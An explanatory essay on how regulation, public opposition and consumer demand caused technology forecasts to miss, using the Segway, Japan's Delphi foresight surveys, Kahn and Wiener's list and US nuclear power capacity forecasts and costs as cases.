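# How regulation, public opposition and consumer preference undid technology forecasts, and what AI forecasts do about them

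## What it means for a forecast to overlook regulation, opposition or demand

Technology forecasts estimate what machines and processes will exist at some future date, what they will do, and how many people will use them. Firms use these estimates to size factories, and governments use them to plan power supply and roads. Many forecasts have been sound about the engineering but badly wrong about the use. Forecasts of nuclear capacity are the best-known example, and the meal pill is probably the most ridiculed. A machine that works may still not become common, because the law may restrict it, people may organise against it, or buyers may not want it, and a forecaster can misjudge any of these.

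The Segway is a small and well-documented case. Dean Kamen, an American inventor of medical devices, unveiled it in December 2001. It is a two-wheeled electric platform that balances itself with gyroscopes and goes where the standing rider leans. The machine worked as he said. Time, which had three months of access to the project before the launch, reported that Andy Grove, the chairman of Intel, learned to ride in under five minutes despite being, he said, bad at balancing. The same article reported the forecasts. John Doerr, a venture capitalist who had backed the company, predicted that it would reach $1 billion in sales faster than any firm in history. The company had built a factory to make 40,000 machines a month by the end of 2002. Kamen said he would stake his reputation on many people in many places getting around this way within ten years.

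Segway sold about 6,000 machines in its first year. Its officials had envisioned perhaps 100,000, and revenue was about $30 million against a projected $350 million, according to *America at 10 M.P.H.* (The New Atlantis, 2004). Total sales had reached only about 140,000 when the Segway's run ended in 2020, according to *The Segway rolls into the sunset* (Fortune, 2020). The factory was planned to make that many machines in three and a half months.

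### From working to used

A feasibility forecast is a forecast of when something can be done, whether or not anyone permits, buys or uses it. A deployment forecast is a forecast of when, or how widely, something will be used. Doerr's billion-dollar forecast was a deployment forecast, but the visible evidence for it was mostly evidence of feasibility. The machine balanced, and the people who tried it enjoyed it.

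Several steps separate the two. The thing works, buyers can afford it, the law allows it, people want it, people use it. The order is loose (a legislature may permit something years before anyone can afford it), but a deployment forecast needs all of them to hold. Even the last is a step of its own. In those projections of EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026) that keep the latest US tailpipe standards, electric cars make up about 53% of new sales by 2032 and still only 40–46% of the cars on the road in 2050, because vehicles stay in service for 18 to 28 years. (EIA is the Energy Information Administration, the US government's energy statistics agency.)

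Some forecasters deliberately separate the steps. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a survey in which AI researchers estimated when unaided machines could accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The full question, which AI Impacts has published, included instructions to ignore tasks where being human is itself the advantage, such as being accepted as a jury member, and to "Think feasibility, not adoption." The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. This definition includes cost, the second step, but excludes law, wants and use. Anyone who reads 2047 as the year when employers will have replaced their staff is adding assumptions about those steps.

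The US Department of Energy has turned this sequence into a checklist. Engineers already use Technology Readiness Levels to rate how close a device is to working, but according to the department's *Adoption Readiness Levels* page, technical feasibility "only tells half of the story". *Commercial Adoption Readiness Assessment Tool (CARAT)* (Tian, Mees and colleagues, 2023) therefore adds 17 risks for an assessor to rate low, medium or high. Three concern what the product offers (delivered cost, performance, ease of use) and three concern the market. Five come under the heading "License to Operate", which covers regulation, government policy, permitting and siting, environmental and safety hazards, and community perception, "whether founded or unfounded". The remaining six concern inputs such as capital, materials and trained workers. These offer an alternative explanation for slow adoption,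 since a technology that works can still spread slowly for lack of electricians, even without regulatory obstacles or public opposition.

The assessor then counts the bad ratings and looks up a score from 1 to 9. With no medium ratings, a technology with two high risks scores 7, one with four scores 3, and one with five scores 1, however well it does on the other twelve. The steep drop is a judgement, and no one has measured it. Tian and colleagues recommend it because a few unsolved high risks can stop a technology. They let users change the table and warn them about false precision. The Niskanen Center (2026), a think tank, describes how a national laboratory applied the tool to a type of battery. *Timing Is everything* proposes a similar pair of scales, one for regulatory readiness and one for market readiness, so that energy planners can count the delay from each.

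### How the forces act

Safety regulation means binding rules that forbid, delay or raise the cost of a technology in order to limit harm. Prohibition is the easiest form to see. In November 2002, San Francisco passed an ordinance banning Segways from every sidewalk in the city and from public transit stations and vehicles (San Francisco Board of Supervisors, 2002). Cost and delay are harder to spot because nobody has to refuse anything. A builder adds a safety system or waits for a second agency to sign off, which raises the price or delays the opening. The Segway's balancing mechanism came from the iBOT, a stair-climbing wheelchair from Kamen's laboratory. A new version of the iBOT entered the US Food and Drug Administration's approval process in 2012, which *The Segway is dead but its technology and vision lives on* (IEEE Spectrum) calls a slog.

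Rules that block a technology can also predate it. Before the Segway, all but three US states barred motorised vehicles from sidewalks, CBS News reported, so in those states it was illegal to ride the product where it was meant to be used when Kamen unveiled it. A rule that holds back one technology may also help its rival. EIA projects that electric cars will make up about 18% of the car fleet in 2050 without the latest tailpipe standards, less than half the share it projects with them. In this case, a forecaster who left out regulation would have forecast too little deployment.

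Public opposition is organised or electoral resistance that acts through politics, courts, siting decisions or boycotts. Complaints count only once they reach somebody with the power to decide. In San Francisco they did so quickly. The Senior Action Network, a group representing 25,000 older residents, lobbied alongside walkers' and cyclists' groups, and the supervisors voted 8 to 2 for the ban, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Scooter Rolls Into a Political Tempest* (2002). Grove also told Time that he feared the machine would attract lawsuits because its backers were wealthy. Siting decisions hardly matter for a scooter, but they can be the main channel for opposition to a reactor or a transmission line, since opponents need to win in only one place to stop the project.

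Consumer preference is what intended users choose when the product is available, legal and priced. If people cannot legally ride a machine, the fact that they don't buy it is no evidence of whether they want it. Economists separate stated preference, which is what people say they would accept or buy, from revealed preference, which is what they do when faced with a real choice. The New Atlantis found that nearly all Segway riders were enthusiastic, but very few people bought one. Chris Daly, the supervisor who introduced San Francisco's ban, had ridden a Segway and called the technology great. Enjoying a free ride is weak evidence even of stated preference, because the riders were not asked about a price. The cheapest model on general sale initially cost $4,950.

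Regulation, opposition and demand affect one another. Opposition leads to rules, which can reduce demand by raising a product's price or limiting where it can be used. Widespread use can also make a product harder to restrict. Dean Kamen was counting on this for the Segway. He told Time that once police and mail carriers had ridden it on sidewalks for a year, no government could plausibly refuse everyone else. That argument is a good one for a product with users, but according to IEEE Spectrum, the Segway was too expensive and too puzzling to win a mass of riders. Cities then pushed it off sidewalks at the urging of pedestrians, and there were few owners to defend it. The company's lobbying may have made matters worse. One San Francisco supervisor said that its expensive lobbyists had backfired.

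### Overlooked, discounted, set aside or blamed later

Thirty years after a forecast, it is easy to say that the forecaster forgot about regulation. That criticism can describe four different situations, which should be judged differently.

Omission here means leaving a social force out of a deployment forecast without saying so. It is hard to prove, because a forecaster may have considered the force without writing about it. The Los Angeles Times wrote that Kamen "failed to foresee" how San Franciscans would take to sharing their sidewalks. On the law, the record from a year earlier contradicts this. Time devoted a long passage to sidewalk rules, and the company already had staff working to keep the machine from being legally classified as a motor vehicle or scooter. The 2001 article does seem to leave out an organised pedestrian lobby. It covers regulators, injury lawyers, carmakers, rival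 manufacturers and price, but mentions no group like the Senior Action Network.

Forecasters of the Segway considered regulation but judged it a weak force. If this was an error, it was one of estimation rather than omission, and reminding them about regulation would not have fixed it. They would have needed better evidence on how regulators and voters behave.

Other forecasters openly set such forces aside. In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke told readers that he was limiting himself to technology, "not the society that will be based upon it", because he thought prediction was possible only in that field. In the same passage, reproduced in Arsov (2025), he played down this limit by saying that science would dominate the future even more than it had the past. This weakens the disclaimer considerably, because it encourages readers to treat a survey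 of possible machines as a survey of the future.

A stricter version is the conditional forecast, which holds only if a stated assumption holds. EIA's main projection assumes that the laws and regulations of December 2025 stay in force until 2050. The agency used to call it the Reference case but now calls it the Counterfactual Baseline and warns readers not to regard it as the most likely case. Alternative cases drop particular rules, without implying how likely a change in the law is, according to EIA's *AEO2026 Release Presentation* (2026). Readers can therefore see that the assumption changes the projection by 22 to 28 percentage points of the car fleet, whereas Clarke's condition comes with no such figure. Even a good condition protects only readers who see it, and people tend to leave it out when they quote the number.

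People sometimes blame regulation, opposition or demand for a failure that had other causes. The Christian Science Monitor's *Inventions that were going to change the world but didn't* attributes the Segway's collapse partly to its being barred from most sidewalks. Yet the company had persuaded 33 states to pass enabling laws before the first consumer deliveries, by the count in CBS News' *Segway Hits Legal Pothole In Bay Area*. Blaming regulation appeals to inventors and investors because it implies that the product wasn't at fault.

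Social forces can push adoption above a forecast as well as below it. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* points to railways, cars, computers and mobile phones, which all spread more widely than people expected, sometimes including their own promoters. It says the main difficulty is "the human factor", meaning what people will choose to do with an invention. Forecasters can also overcorrect, by predicting more delay or refusal from social forces than occurs. There is a hint of this in the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, which scores a set of forecasts made for 2025. The forecasters were about right on AI benchmarks, too low on revenue growth and too high on how much the issue would matter to the public. This is weak evidence of overcorrection, because it covers only one year and public attention is not the same as opposition.

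### Attributing the error

Attribution is the judgement of how much of a forecast's error a given cause explains. Four questions get at it:

1. What did the forecaster predict, and was it feasibility or deployment?
2. What did the forecaster assume about law, opposition and demand, whether in so many words or by silence?
3. What happened?
4. Would the forecast have come true without the force in question?

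Most after-the-fact explanations stop at the third. The fourth can be written as arithmetic. Let F be the forecast, A the actual outcome, and C the outcome that would have occurred without the force. The share of the error that the force explains is (C − A) / (F − A). F and A are usually on record, but C never is and has to be estimated from places where the force was absent, or from the years before and after a rule changed.

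For the Segway's first year, the forecast (F) was 100,000 sales and the actual figure (A) was 6,000, a miss of 94,000. If sidewalk rules explained half of that miss, lifting them would have sold another 47,000 machines, raising total sales almost ninefold. That is hard to believe, because two thirds of the states already allowed Segways on sidewalks and Los Angeles was not considering a ban. Warehouses are an even cleaner comparison because sidewalk laws do not apply indoors. Both Grove and Jeff Bezos of Amazon had expected the corporate market to be the strong one, but in 2004 The New Atlantis reported Segways in only a few warehouses.

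A count of the states that allowed the Segway understates the effect of regulation, because Kamen designed it for crowded city centres, where the rules had the most effect. About half of those states let their cities opt out, Chicago had not passed the ordinance that Illinois law required, and the company expected New York City to admit only government and commercial users in the first year. Still, regulation seems to have contributed less to the first-year miss than weak demand for a product that cost too much and filled a gap between walking and driving that few people felt.

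Consumer preference easily becomes the label for whatever part of a missed forecast other causes don't explain, but some of that remainder may come from a bad estimate. The New Atlantis attributed the shortfall more to unrealistic expectations than to the product. A claim that people did not want something needs its own evidence, ideally that people declined to buy it where they legally could.

The shares also need not add up to one. Suppose a high price alone would have held sales to 6,000, and so would a ban alone. Removing either one changes nothing, so the formula gives each a share of zero, although together they account for the entire miss. Now suppose the product would have sold as forecast under either the price or the ban alone, but not under both. Removing either one then makes the forecast correct, so each gets a share of one. When two forces interact like this, it is sensible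 to estimate C with each removed separately and then with both removed, and to give a range.

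## Scored collections of past forecasts

Finding out how often forecasts go wrong, and what usually causes it, requires scoring every item on a list of old forecasts, including the dull ones and the ones that came true. Well-known failures such as the Segway can't show this, because they are well known for having failed. Several researchers have scored whole lists. The largest exercise, from Japan, also required scorers to give a reason for each failure, so it comes closest to counting how often social causes are blamed.

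### Japan's Delphi surveys

A Delphi survey, a method developed by the American research organisation RAND Corporation, collects forecasts from a large group of experts in rounds. The organisers send out a questionnaire, summarise the answers, then send the same people the same questions with the summary. After seeing the summary, some respondents move towards the majority, so the answers bunch together. The median answer in the last round becomes the forecast.

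Japan has run such surveys about every five years since 1971, each with two rounds and a thirty-year horizon. Each survey lists several hundred "topics", short statements of possible developments such as an HIV vaccine or a worldwide network for hotel bookings, and the experts estimate the year each will happen. *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo, 2011) reports 644 topics in the first survey and 1,149 in the fifth, in 1992. Yokoo works at the National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP), the government institute that has run the surveys since the fifth.

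Regulators and buyers had nothing to do with the surveys' errors on cloning and cancer. The experts in the sixth survey expected livestock to be cloned from body cells in 2015, but they answered just before the news of Dolly the sheep came out in February 1997. Yokoo gives this as a case where it mattered that a median drops the views of a far-sighted minority. For other topics, the expected date kept moving later. In 1977 the experts expected a way to stop cancer from spreading by 1993, in 1992 they expected it by 2007 or 2011, and in the ninth survey they expected a drug for it by 2023.

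The people answering are mostly people who make things. In the ninth survey, 77% of respondents worked in research and development, according to NISTEP's *The 9th Science and Technology Foresight* (2010). The organisers told them to assume that no world war and no economy-wrecking natural disaster would occur in the next thirty years. That makes the results conditional forecasts, but the condition covered neither law nor public acceptance. (The ninth survey did ask for separate dates for technical and social realisation.)

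During the ninth survey, twelve expert panels also judged which topics from the first five surveys had come about by the end of 2009. NISTEP calls these topics "realised".

| Survey | Topics asked | Topics judged | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 644 | 615 | 217 (35%) | 223 (36%) | 175 (28%) |
| 1977 | 656 | 645 | 185 (29%) | 259 (40%) | 201 (31%) |
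| 1982 | 800 | 779 | 195 (25%) | 379 (49%) | 205 (26%) |
| 1987 | 1,071 | 1,018 | 172 (17%) | 527 (52%) | 319 (31%) |
| 1992 | 1,149 | 995 | 95 (10%) | 596 (60%) | 304 (31%) |

NISTEP's headline figure is that about 70% of topics were at least partly realised, but only 21% of the 4,052 topics were fully realised. The criteria for partial realisation are lenient, because a topic counts if it named two things and one of them happened, if some of what it required happened, or if its wording was vague enough to read either way.

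The full realization rate fell from 35% to 10% only partly because the later surveys have had less time. *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011), by Japan's Institute for Future Engineering (未来工学研究所), found that about twenty years after each survey, 28% of the first survey's topics had been fully realized, compared with 10% of the fifth's. The topics may have become harder, or the panels may have become stricter.

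The rules for choosing which topics to judge also inflate the results slightly. The panels left out topics that the experts had expected to come about after 2009, unless they already had. The 1992 survey had 227 of these late topics. The panels counted 73 as successes and left out the other 154. Without the 73, the success rate for that survey falls from 69% to 67%.

A bigger problem for studying social forces is that the panels did not compare the forecast year with the actual year, because the actual year is often hard to determine. If experts had forecast a medical device for 1990 and a licensing dispute had delayed it until 2008, the panels would have counted the forecast as a success. Delay is one of the most common effects of regulation, but this method detects only delays that were still running in 2009.

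The results do reflect timing indirectly. In the first three surveys, more than 80% of the topics expected within 15 years had come about at least in part by 2009. The share was about 70% for topics expected in 16 to 20 years, about half for those expected in 21 to 25 years, and a little over 30% for those expected later. These figures exaggerate how much better experts are at short range, because near-term topics had more time to come about late and still be counted.

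### The reasons the panels gave

For each topic that had not come about, the panels chose from five reasons: technical problems, social problems, cost, the arrival of an alternative technology, and low need. These only partly match the categories of regulation, opposition and consumer preference. "Social problems" covers regulation, opposition and cases where institutions never got around to acting. "Low need" is closest to consumer preference, though the users are often laboratories or ministries.

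Technical problems were the most frequent reason overall. In medicine and health care they accounted for more than 75% of the failures in all five surveys. Cost was also a major reason in energy, transport, construction, space and marine technology, and it was the most frequent one in some of these fields. Alternative technologies mattered most in communications, where they accounted for around 30% of the failures from the 1987 and 1992 surveys. The English version of Yokoo's article applies this 30% to all fields, but the Japanese original, 横尾 (2010), *過去の予測調査に挙げられた科学技術は実現したのか*, limits it to communications. NISTEP charts the reasons by field without totalling them, so its assessment gives a rough ranking of causes but no overall percentage for social ones.

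Social problems and low need made up a relatively large share of the reasons in the first two surveys. In the first, low need was a common reason in social development and in food and agriculture. In the second, it was by far the main reason for leisure and forestry topics. The share of technical problems grew with each later survey.

The questions changed between surveys, so the falling share of failures blamed on society doesn't show that Japanese society became more accommodating. The first survey asked about housing, leisure and urban development, and many topics in the first two had a social side. Later surveys included more basic science, and by 1992 they had a section on elementary particles. The wording matters too, because some topics forecast that something will be explained or developed, while others forecast its practical or widespread use. Forecasts of the first kind are only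 about feasibility, so consumers and regulators can't prove them wrong by declining to use the result. The more of these feasibility forecasts a survey contains, the smaller the share of failures its panels can attribute to society.

Yokoo lists 13 failures from the 1992 survey. All ranked among its 100 most important topics, and the experts had expected them by 2009. The panels blamed technical difficulty alone for seven, including an HIV vaccine, the prevention of cancer metastasis and the industrial use of room-temperature superconductors. They gave a purely social reason for two, founding an educational organisation for earth science and disposing of high-level nuclear waste. Raising average five-year cancer survival above 70% failed for technical, social and cost reasons together. An instrument for detecting substances at parts per trillion failed because there was little need for it.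 One of the remaining two failed because of cost, and the other lost out to an alternative technology.

A social reason or low need played at least some part in four of the 13 topics, or 31%. That sample is too small to establish a general rate. Even if it were random, the true share could be anywhere from about 9% to 61%. It is not random, and the selection probably lowers the share. Yokoo notes that topics that failed through low need tended to have low importance ratings from the start, so a list drawn from the 100 most important will miss most of them.

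### How far to trust the reasons

Yokoo also lists 16 failures with non-technical causes from across the surveys, and these show how much the labels depend on interpretation. One is the electronic newspaper, delivered by satellite or terrestrial broadcast with a scrambled signal to protect subscriptions. In 1987, experts expected it to be in wide use by 2001. The panels attributed its failure to low need, but many people were reading newspapers on the web by 2009, so "alternative technology" would have fitted at least as well. A count of products that consumers rejected would therefore depend on which label the panel chose.

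Some of the failures labelled social were forecasts of a public decision. One topic was the government spending about 1% of the construction cost of public buildings on their appearance. Another was a standard for using genetically modified organisms in the open environment, after which useful ones would go into practical use. Experts who got these wrong had not overlooked regulation, since a rule was part of what they were predicting.

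Cost is the label most likely to hide the effect of regulation, because a panel reviewing a technology that rules made more expensive may notice only the expense. The Japanese label is closer to "cost and other problems", so it also covers problems other than cost. It appears most often in energy, transport and construction, where safety rules and siting disputes are common. Some of the failures in these fields probably belong under social problems, but nobody has checked how many.

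The panels had limited time for such distinctions. The five surveys contained 4,320 topics, an average of 360 per panel, although panels could keep a verdict of "realised" from a 2004 assessment. Each panel met three times and reviewed the old topics at the second meeting, which also covered the interim results of the new survey. Most of the published examples list only one reason, so any second cause is missing, and NISTEP describes no comparison with places where the obstacle was absent.

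The lead of technical problems also does not show that society rarely gets in the way, because a technology has to work before anyone can refuse it. Medicine is among the most heavily regulated fields in the surveys, yet technical problems dominate its failures. A drug that does not stop metastasis never comes up for approval, so its failure does not show how a regulator or a patient would have treated one that did. To learn how often social forces stop technologies that work, one would have to exclude the technical failures. That leaves six of Yokoo's 13 examples, counting the cancer survival target. Social reasons or low need played a part in four of them, but six cases are far too few to estimate a rate.

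未来工学研究所's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2022) describes a later, larger review, conducted for NISTEP, of 1,596 topics from the fifth, sixth and seventh surveys. Of these, 1,065 came from the seventh survey, 384 appeared only in the sixth, and 147 were topics from the fifth that earlier panels had marked as failures. The reviewers first searched for press releases and news reports. They then asked NISTEP's network of experts about the doubtful cases in an online questionnaire, and decided the verdicts in meetings and interviews with people experienced in foresight. About 70% of the topics had come about at least in part, a similar share to before.

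This review kept the five reasons for failure and added reasons for success, separating technologies adopted to meet a need from those driven by research. Demand could therefore appear as a cause of success as well as failure. The published summary gives only the overall rate. A breakdown by cause would be especially useful because the seventh survey deliberately included non-technical topics such as institutions and lifestyles, as 未来工学研究所's *The Seventh Technology Foresight* (2012) explains.

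### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

The best-known American list of this kind is in *The Year 2000* (1967), by Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist turned futurist, and Anthony Wiener. It names one hundred technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright scored the list in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002). The fullest short account of the scoring is Muehlhauser's *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (2016), written for a philanthropic funder that wanted to know how far to trust long-range forecasts.

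Albright asked eight people with scientific backgrounds in industry and universities to mark each item from 1 to 5. A 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, and a 2 meant a good one that had. A 3 meant "not yet", a 4 meant wrong, and a 5 meant that the judge could not see what the forecasters had been thinking. About 45% of the items had an average mark of 2 or lower and so counted as accurate.

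Kahn and Wiener had expected to do much better. They wrote that for every item one could find a responsible opinion that it was very likely, and that they would probably agree in 90–95% of cases. This might mean only that they thought most items had good odds. Muehlhauser argues, from a second list in the same book, that they expected 90–95% of the main list to come true. They described the second list's 25 "less likely" items as even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five", which means odds between 1:5 and 5:1, or probabilities between about 17% and 83%. If they thought every item on the main list was more likely than these, they must have given each a probability above 83%. They were overconfident on either reading. However, many items were vague, and no poll from the time shows how obvious the successful ones looked in 1967.

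Albright's scoring does not record why forecasts failed. Three of the four worst-rated items were human hibernation for months, human hibernation for hours or days, and the use of nuclear explosives for purposes such as mining and excavation. Nobody could put a person into hibernation in 1967 or in 2000. But nuclear explosives could already move earth when the book came out, so something other than a simple failure to make the device kept them out of mining.

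Accuracy varied by field. In Albright's results, forecasts about computing and communication were right about 80% of the time, far above the average for the list. Similarly, in the Japanese panels' 1982 survey, 51% of the topics in communications, information and electronics had fully come about, compared with 25% of all topics. Forecasts about transport and energy generally did badly.

Success rates by field cannot separate two explanations for why forecasts about computers did better than others. One is that computers faced fewer regulatory obstacles. A firm could buy a computer without a siting hearing or a safety licence, whereas a power station needs both. The other is that computers became cheaper and faster for decades at a rate that few other machines have matched, which would have given computer forecasts a higher success rate even if every field had faced identical rules.

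### Effects and markets

In *The Accuracy of Technological Forecasts, 1890–1940* (1976), George Wise checked Americans' public predictions about 18 technologies and their social, economic and political effects. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. Predictions about effects were less accurate than predictions about the technologies themselves, and technical expertise made little difference.

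This fits the idea that forecasters understand machines better than they understand the people who will use them. But part of the gap arises because a predicted effect usually depends both on the technology arriving and on people then responding as expected. If forecasters were right about the technology half the time and right about the response in 80% of those cases, their predictions about effects would succeed 40% of the time, even though they understood people better than machines. Showing that forecasters are especially weak on society would require scoring the effects only for technologies that did arrive.

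In *The UK Technology Foresight Programme* (2009), Fabian Brandes tested expert estimates from Britain's mid-1990s Delphi survey and found them too optimistic. Such optimism has no single cause, since a forecaster can predict too early a date by underestimating an engineering problem or by forgetting about planning permission.

Steven Schnaars, a marketing professor, puts far more of the blame on demand in *Megamistakes* (1989), which looks back at forecasts of growth markets, many of them from the American business press. He found that most had failed, and his main explanation is that forecasters were so taken with the technology that they neglected to ask whether customers would want the product at the price. The Segway drew the same complaint, and it is persuasive in many of his cases. But he chose forecasts of sales, while the Japanese surveys consisted largely of research goals. By the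 time a business magazine predicts a growth market for a product, the product has usually got past the technical problems that dominate the Japanese results. Demand would therefore account for more of the failures in his collection even if both groups of forecasters had been equally careless about it.

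## Nuclear power: capacity forecasts, cost studies and opposition

A nuclear power station uses the heat from splitting uranium atoms to make steam and drive a generator. The technology proved feasible early, when a full-scale plant at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, reached its design power in December 1957. By 1993 reactors were producing 21% of US electricity, but officials had expected far more. The forecasts, orders and outcome are all on record, so the causes of the shortfall can be quantified, which the Japanese failure codes did not allow.

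Forecasters usually measured nuclear power by capacity, the most power that plants can deliver at one moment. A large reactor has a capacity of about one gigawatt (GW), or a billion watts. The main American forecaster was the Atomic Energy Commission, the federal agency that promoted and licensed civilian reactors until Congress split it up in 1974.

### The forecasts and the record

The Atomic Energy Commission's early long-range forecast was too low. In 1962 the Commission projected 40 GW of nuclear capacity by 1980, but McPeak (1981), in *Nuclear Power Choices and the Future*, counted 54.6 GW at the end of 1979. Utilities had ordered reactors faster than the Commission expected, and it then raised its forecasts. In its *Nuclear power 1973-2000* (1972), the most likely figure for 1980 was 151 GW, nearly three times the actual capacity, even though the forecast looked only eight years ahead.

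In 1972, the Commission forecast 825 to 1,500 GW of nuclear capacity for 2000, according to Gielecki and Hewlett's *Commercial Nuclear Electric Power in the United States*. Capacity in 2000 was 98 GW, so even the low end of the forecast was more than eight times the actual figure. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences quotes a single forecast of 1,200 GW for the same year and credits it to EIA. This is probably the Commission's middle case, since it falls within the Commission's range and EIA did not exist until 1977.

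Other forecasters made the same mistake. McPeak collected thirteen forecasts of nuclear capacity in 1980, made between 1964 and 1975 by government bodies, industry groups and trade magazines. He raised those that expected reactors to run more of the time than they did, and lowered others because the country used less energy than forecast. After these adjustments, the thirteen forecasts averaged 119 GW, which was 64 GW too high and more than twice the actual capacity. Because of the downward adjustments, that gap leaves out part of the error about demand.

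Expectations for nuclear capacity in 2000 fell quickly after 1974. According to a report from the government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL), the Commission's low case was 850 GW in 1974, and its successor agency cut this to 625 GW a year later. In 1979 GAO, the auditing office of Congress, built a 340 GW scenario from existing orders and officials' expectations before the Three Mile Island accident that March.

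| Year of forecast | Forecaster | Nuclear capacity in 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | Atomic Energy Commission, full range | 825–1,500 GW |
| 1974 | Atomic Energy Commission, low case | 850 GW |
| 1975 | Its successor agency, low case | 625 GW |
| 1979 | GAO scenario, ignoring Three Mile Island | 340 GW |
| | Actual | 98 GW |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because two are low cases and GAO's is one scenario among several. Still, forecasts had fallen about three quarters of the way from 1,200 GW to 98 GW before the accident could affect them.

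### What the forecasters assumed

The Atomic Energy Commission prepared its 1962 estimates of electricity demand with the Federal Power Commission, which regulated interstate power sales. Holl, Anders and Buck (1986) recount in *United States Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984* that the Atomic Energy Commission expected American energy consumption to double by 1990. It thought reactors could supply as much as two thirds of the country's electricity by 2000, though it cautioned that this was optimistic. Such growth seemed a safe assumption because electricity use had risen by about 7% a year for most of the time since the Second World War, while prices fell.

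The forecasters expected cheap fuel to outweigh expensive construction. Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told President Kennedy in the covering letter to the Commission's *Civilian Nuclear Power* (1962) that nuclear power was close to becoming competitive in regions with expensive fuel, and would be competitive there by 1968. He added that the Commission had not tried to appraise how major research programmes might change the cost of other energy sources. This was a major omission, because a reactor that meets its cost target can still be undercut by cheaper coal.

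The Commission considered both regulation and waste but misjudged them. The 1962 report listed efficient licensing among the requirements for commercial acceptance, and a 1967 supplement called for simpler procedures, "almost parenthetically" in the words of Holl and colleagues. The Commission was itself the licensing authority and seems to have regarded delay as an administrative problem that it could fix. It also expected industry to have methods for handling the most radioactive waste soon.

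### How much slower demand explains

If US electricity demand had kept growing at 7% a year from 1972 to 2000, it would have multiplied by 6.65. According to EIA, actual generation rose from about 1.75 trillion kilowatt-hours to 3.8 trillion, a factor of 2.17, or 2.8% a year.

Correcting the 1,200 GW forecast only for demand, and keeping the share of supply it implied for nuclear power, gives a capacity in 2000 of 1,200 × 2.17 / 6.65, or about 392 GW. Slower demand therefore accounts for 808 GW of the 1,102 GW miss, or 73%, before considering safety rules, protests or cost overruns. The same calculation gives 76% for the bottom of the Commission's range and 72% for the top.

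The 7% is the post-war trend, but the Commission may have assumed that growth would slow towards the end of the century. If it assumed 6% a year, demand would explain 63% of the miss. Utilities mostly build new plants to meet growth, so slower growth cuts construction proportionally more than total supply. If nuclear power had kept its expected share of additions to supply, rather than of all supply, demand would explain about 85% of the miss.

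These percentages depend on correcting demand first. The formula in the opening section instead removes one force and leaves everything else as it actually was. If demand had grown at 7% and nuclear power had supplied its actual share, capacity in 2000 would have been about 300 GW. By this method, slower demand explains only 202 GW of the miss, or 18%.

Both calculations are right, but they differ because the two errors multiply. The forecast was too high by a factor of 12.2 because it overestimated demand by a factor of 3.1 and nuclear power's share by a factor of 4.0. Reporting those two factors is safer than saying that demand explains "most" or "little" of the miss, because either description depends on an arbitrary choice of which error to correct first.

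Demand also depended partly on regulation. Growth in electricity use slowed partly because prices rose, and in places prices rose because customers were paying for expensive reactors. But the slowdown extended well beyond electricity. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences reproduces several early-1970s projections of total US energy use in 2000, including oil, gas and coal. Nearly all were far too high, because they assumed people would keep using energy as they had when oil was cheap.

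In 1964 the Federal Power Commission expected 70 GW of nuclear capacity in 1980, supplying 19% of 2.8 trillion kilowatt-hours. McPeak compares this with 54.6 GW in 1979, which supplied 11.4% of 2.25 trillion. The capacity forecast was 28% too high, which is respectable for a forecast made 16 years ahead. The forecast of nuclear electricity was more than double the outcome, because the forecasters also expected reactors to deliver 85% of their maximum output over a year and they delivered 53%.

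Regulation explains some of that poor performance. Five east coast plants closed for safety checks in March 1979, and others closed after Three Mile Island. Together they made up about 22% of US nuclear capacity. But the average was already low before then, and Gielecki and Hewlett attribute the high outage rates of the 1980s partly to corroding components and bad management, as well as to new rules. By 1992 the average had risen to nearly 71%, even though regulation was stricter than in 1979.

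### What made reactors expensive

Slower growth in demand still leaves a fourfold error unexplained, and cost is the obvious possible explanation. Safety rules, inexperience, poor management, high interest rates and low productivity on the building site can all raise construction costs. The studies disagree mainly about how much each contributed to the increase.

The first commercial prices, which persuaded other utilities to buy reactors, understated what a reactor cost to build. In December 1963 a New Jersey utility announced that General Electric would build it a 515-megawatt reactor at Oyster Creek for a firm price, adjustable only for inflation. Utilities bought eight more of these "turnkey" plants. Within four years of the announcement they had ordered 75 reactors, many without price guarantees. The manufacturers ran into heavy unexpected costs on the fixed-price plants, as Gielecki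 and Hewlett note.

Utilities also ordered larger reactors before anyone had run one of that size. In 1967 they were ordering reactors of 800 to 1,100 megawatts, while the plant cited as the largest in operation was still one from the 1962 fleet that produced 255 megawatts. Holl and colleagues say that cost estimates were proving too optimistic before the end of the 1960s. Most of the rules that the industry later blamed date from the 1970s, so some of the cost error came before them.

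*Power Plant Cost Escalation* (1981), by the energy analyst Charles Komanoff, was the best-known early attempt to separate the causes. Komanoff gathered the construction costs of 46 American reactors and 116 coal-fired units completed during the 1970s and removed inflation and interest. Between 1971 and 1978, the cost per unit of capacity rose by 142% for reactors and 68% for coal plants, so nuclear construction became about 44% more expensive relative to coal.

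Komanoff used regression, a statistical method that estimates how cost varies with several factors at once, and attributed most of the increase in nuclear costs to tighter safety rules. He argued that more reactors mean more chances of an accident, so regulators must make each one safer to keep the total risk from rising. He therefore used the size of the nuclear sector as a proxy for the strictness of regulation. But this variable would also capture anything else that worsened as the sector grew, such as site productivity. Coal plants don't provide a regulation-free baseline either, because they were installing pollution controls over the same years.

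*Nuclear Power in an Age of Uncertainty* (1984), by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, gives a broader set of joint reasons why no utility would consider a new reactor: uncertain demand, very high construction costs, operating problems, growing regulation and growing opposition. It judged that changes imposed on half-built plants had been very costly, but also found that some utilities had underestimated how hard the technology was to manage. Its most useful evidence is that several utilities had recently met their budgets and schedules under the existing rules. Others had fallen far short. A consortium in Washington State had stopped work on a reactor that was 60% complete after investing $2.1 billion. Differences in management must explain much of this gap, but the comparison does not show what the successful plants would have cost under the rules of 1967.

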